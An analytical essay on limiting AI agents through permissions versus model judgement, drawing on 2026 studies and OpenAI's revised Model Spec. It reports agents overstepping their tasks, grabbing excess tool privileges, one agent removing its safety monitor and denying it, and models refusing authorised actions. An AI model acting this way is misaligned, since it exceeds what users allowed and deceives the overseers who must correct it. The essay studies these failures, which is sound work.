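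A spending cap limits the loss but still allows cheaper mistakes. Preventing an agent from buying a $700 non-refundable ticket to London, Ontario, requires a limit on the destination. Lowering the cap is a poor substitute. If the costs of acceptable trips are normally distributed with a mean of $3,200 and a standard deviation of $500, a $4,000 cap would block about 5% of them. A $3,500 cap would block about 27% and reduce the largest possible loss by only an eighth.

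An AI agent can overstep its task without spending any money. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including arrangements for an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's goals. For example, the agent called the airport without being asked and read the user's bank activity to help with the trip's budget. Reading bank records could seem helpful, and only a limit on what data the agent can access would stop it.

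### How often agents exceed their task

Users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, so the agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests this with harmless jobs, such as tidying up files, in which an agent can finish the job but also do damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, reports about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. Agents took many more unrequested actions in products that let them carry on freely than in one that asked before continuing.

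Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases. The survey treats this as a sign that the agent was checking its actions against the statement and had not worked out the limits of the task. That is a fair criticism of the agent's judgement, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit an agent, because stating the scope plainly worked.

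Agents can overreach without prompt injection, and it may not be the main cause. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier test, AuthorizationBench, in which agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. Isolating untrusted text would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Agents that asked the user first overreached less.

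*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job, and did so more often after a tool had temporarily failed. General safety training did not reliably prevent this, and instructions in the prompt were only of limited help after a failure.

Training aimed at the problem did better. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a small model trained to use no more authority than a task needed. Excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%, so caution did not make the model less useful. But the researchers had defined in advance how much authority each task required, which nobody does for an ordinary user's errands. An error rate of 0.79% is also too high for an agent with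 access to a company's payroll.

### Where the analogy with chatbots holds

Restricting an agent works best when the restriction makes an outcome impossible and software outside the model enforces it. An agent with no payment tool cannot buy anything, no matter how many instructions to do so come from a user or a web page, as long as none of its other tools can spend money indirectly. A guided story protects teenagers in a similar way because it gives them no way to start a personal conversation.

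A ban on romance or therapy depends on how a model interprets each message, so it is much more like telling an agent to spend sensibly than like giving it no payment tool. The case for least privilege in software therefore lends little support to limits on relationship, function and topic, even though companies describe both as restricting what an AI system can do.

Time limits also work differently for agents. Hours spent with a chatbot can harm a teenager by displacing sleep or time with friends, but an agent can do harm in a second by deleting a folder. The 2025 *Model Spec* required every agreed scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. A timer can halt a job that has run out of control, but it does little to prevent a quick mistake.

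### Harms that narrowing does not remove

Least privilege cannot prevent harm that a system does using only the authority its task requires. An agent that clears out old email needs some way to remove messages, so it can remove the wrong ones. A developer can make the mistake less serious by letting the agent archive messages but not delete them, which is close to what the 2025 *Model Spec* recommends. There is no such substitute when the agent has to send an email. Similarly, the ability to converse that makes a companion chatbot useful also lets it talk a lonely teenager out of seeing a cousin.

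Permissions also protect the person who grants them better than they protect anyone else. Suppose an AI travel agent reserves tables at ten London restaurants, at no charge, so that its user can choose on the night. The user authorised restaurant bookings and has spent nothing, but nine restaurants may each lose an evening's trade on a table. If the restaurants charged deposits to protect themselves, the user's spending cap would limit the number of bookings, but only because of those deposits. Most limits on chatbots protect the user from the conversation, so this problem is much more common with agents.

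The analogy is weakest when people are paying for an agent that can do many kinds of tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an agent's value lies in its flexibility. This tempts developers to give it many tools and passwords from the start. A general-purpose agent limited to travel would be a different and less useful product. One compromise is to have software limit the agent's permissions for each task, based on the user's request. But requests can be ambiguous, and someone could manipulate the prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended.

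Asking the user to approve each action is another compromise, but it becomes less effective with use. If one request in 50 is improper, a user will approve an average of 49 before the first they should refuse, and by then may be approving requests without reading them. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives this habit as a reason not to make scopes too narrow. Approval would be more useful if agents asked for it only before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

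### Relying on judgement

OpenAI's current guidance puts more weight on the model's judgement. On 29 October 2026 the company published a new edition of the *Model Spec*, organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

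One of the new examples shows why this is appealing. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new edition with the previous one, OpenAI counts both placing the order at once and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. A rule that blocked desserts would also block a birthday cake, and a spending cap would allow any cake priced below it.

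Judgement would also help the traveller in London. If the airline cancels the flight home at midnight and the trip has already cost $3,950, a rigid agent can only stop, but one with judgement could find a room, explain that it costs $150 and ask for permission to exceed the budget. This is compatible with the cap because the agent decides what to ask and the user decides whether to raise the limit.

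The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps many limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI still sets boundaries for its models, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A developer can therefore still confine a chatbot to recipes. The model must also cooperate with authorised people who want to correct it or shut it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, highlights a new rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly.

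But OpenAI did loosen one rule. Users can now explicitly override the requirement to control side effects, which they could not do before. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model still needs explicit and specific permission before it imposes a large unexpected burden on the user, or harms others beyond what social norms allow. That would help the nine restaurants if the user had not thought about them, but it might not if the user explicitly asked for all ten tables. Mowshowitz regretted the change but cited an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

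A greater difficulty is that a model given good guidance may still judge badly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, the week before the document appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An agent without permission to change its monitor would have found it harder to remove, whatever its judgement. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about handling difficult cases.

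Poor judgement can also make an agent too cautious. *DelegationBench* cites a study in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. The high rates of overreach in AuthorizationBench seem to contradict this. The results may differ because models judge an action more strictly when they are asked to approve it in a test than when it would help them finish a job.

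For expensive or irreversible actions, it makes sense to limit in software what an agent can do and rely on the model's judgement within those limits. Developers have to rely more on that judgement when nobody can specify the harm in advance, as in many conversations.

### Companions that can act

A companion chatbot becomes an agent when it can use tools or start conversations. Suppose the ship's navigator in the hypothetical 15-year-old's story can now send notifications, read the teenager's messages and manage a calendar. When the cousin's invitation arrives, the navigator could decline it to keep the evening free for the story. In the original conversation, the teenager made that choice. The 2025 *Model Spec* would have prohibited the navigator from declining, since it let a model suggest how to approach a peer but not contact the peer on its own initiative. Denying the navigator access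 to messages and the calendar would prevent this more reliably.

A chatbot that can start conversations also weakens a time cap. A teenager's two-hour daily allowance could be split into 60 two-minute exchanges, one every 15 minutes from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. The total would be legal under California's coming rules for children, but the interruptions would make it hard for the teenager to concentrate on homework. The state's default ban on push notifications addresses this directly. Such a rule is closer to least privilege than a ban on affectionate language is, because software can enforce it without judging what any message means.

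Memory is harder to limit, because an agent needs it to do useful work. Suppose a 17-year-old spends three days planning a trip with a general-purpose assistant and mentions a nut allergy on the first day. New York's law, which bars the use of personal or health information more than 12 hours old, appears to forbid the assistant from taking the allergy into account on the second day. OpenAI's new guidance is more flexible. Under it, the model should carry forward relevant preferences, distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and respect the user's privacy. It should also encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and not replace those relationships. This would protect the teenager with the allergy, but it relies on the model to recognise when remembering that the teenager ate lunch alone is helpful and when it increases the teenager's reliance on the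 assistant.

Separating permissions by purpose would avoid part of this dilemma. The navigator could remember the story without reading the teenager's messages, and a separate travel tool could store the allergy without using it in conversation. Taking every tool away from companions would be simpler, but it would remove some good uses. For example, the navigator could buy the teenager a bus ticket to visit the cousin, with a $20 limit and a parent's approval.
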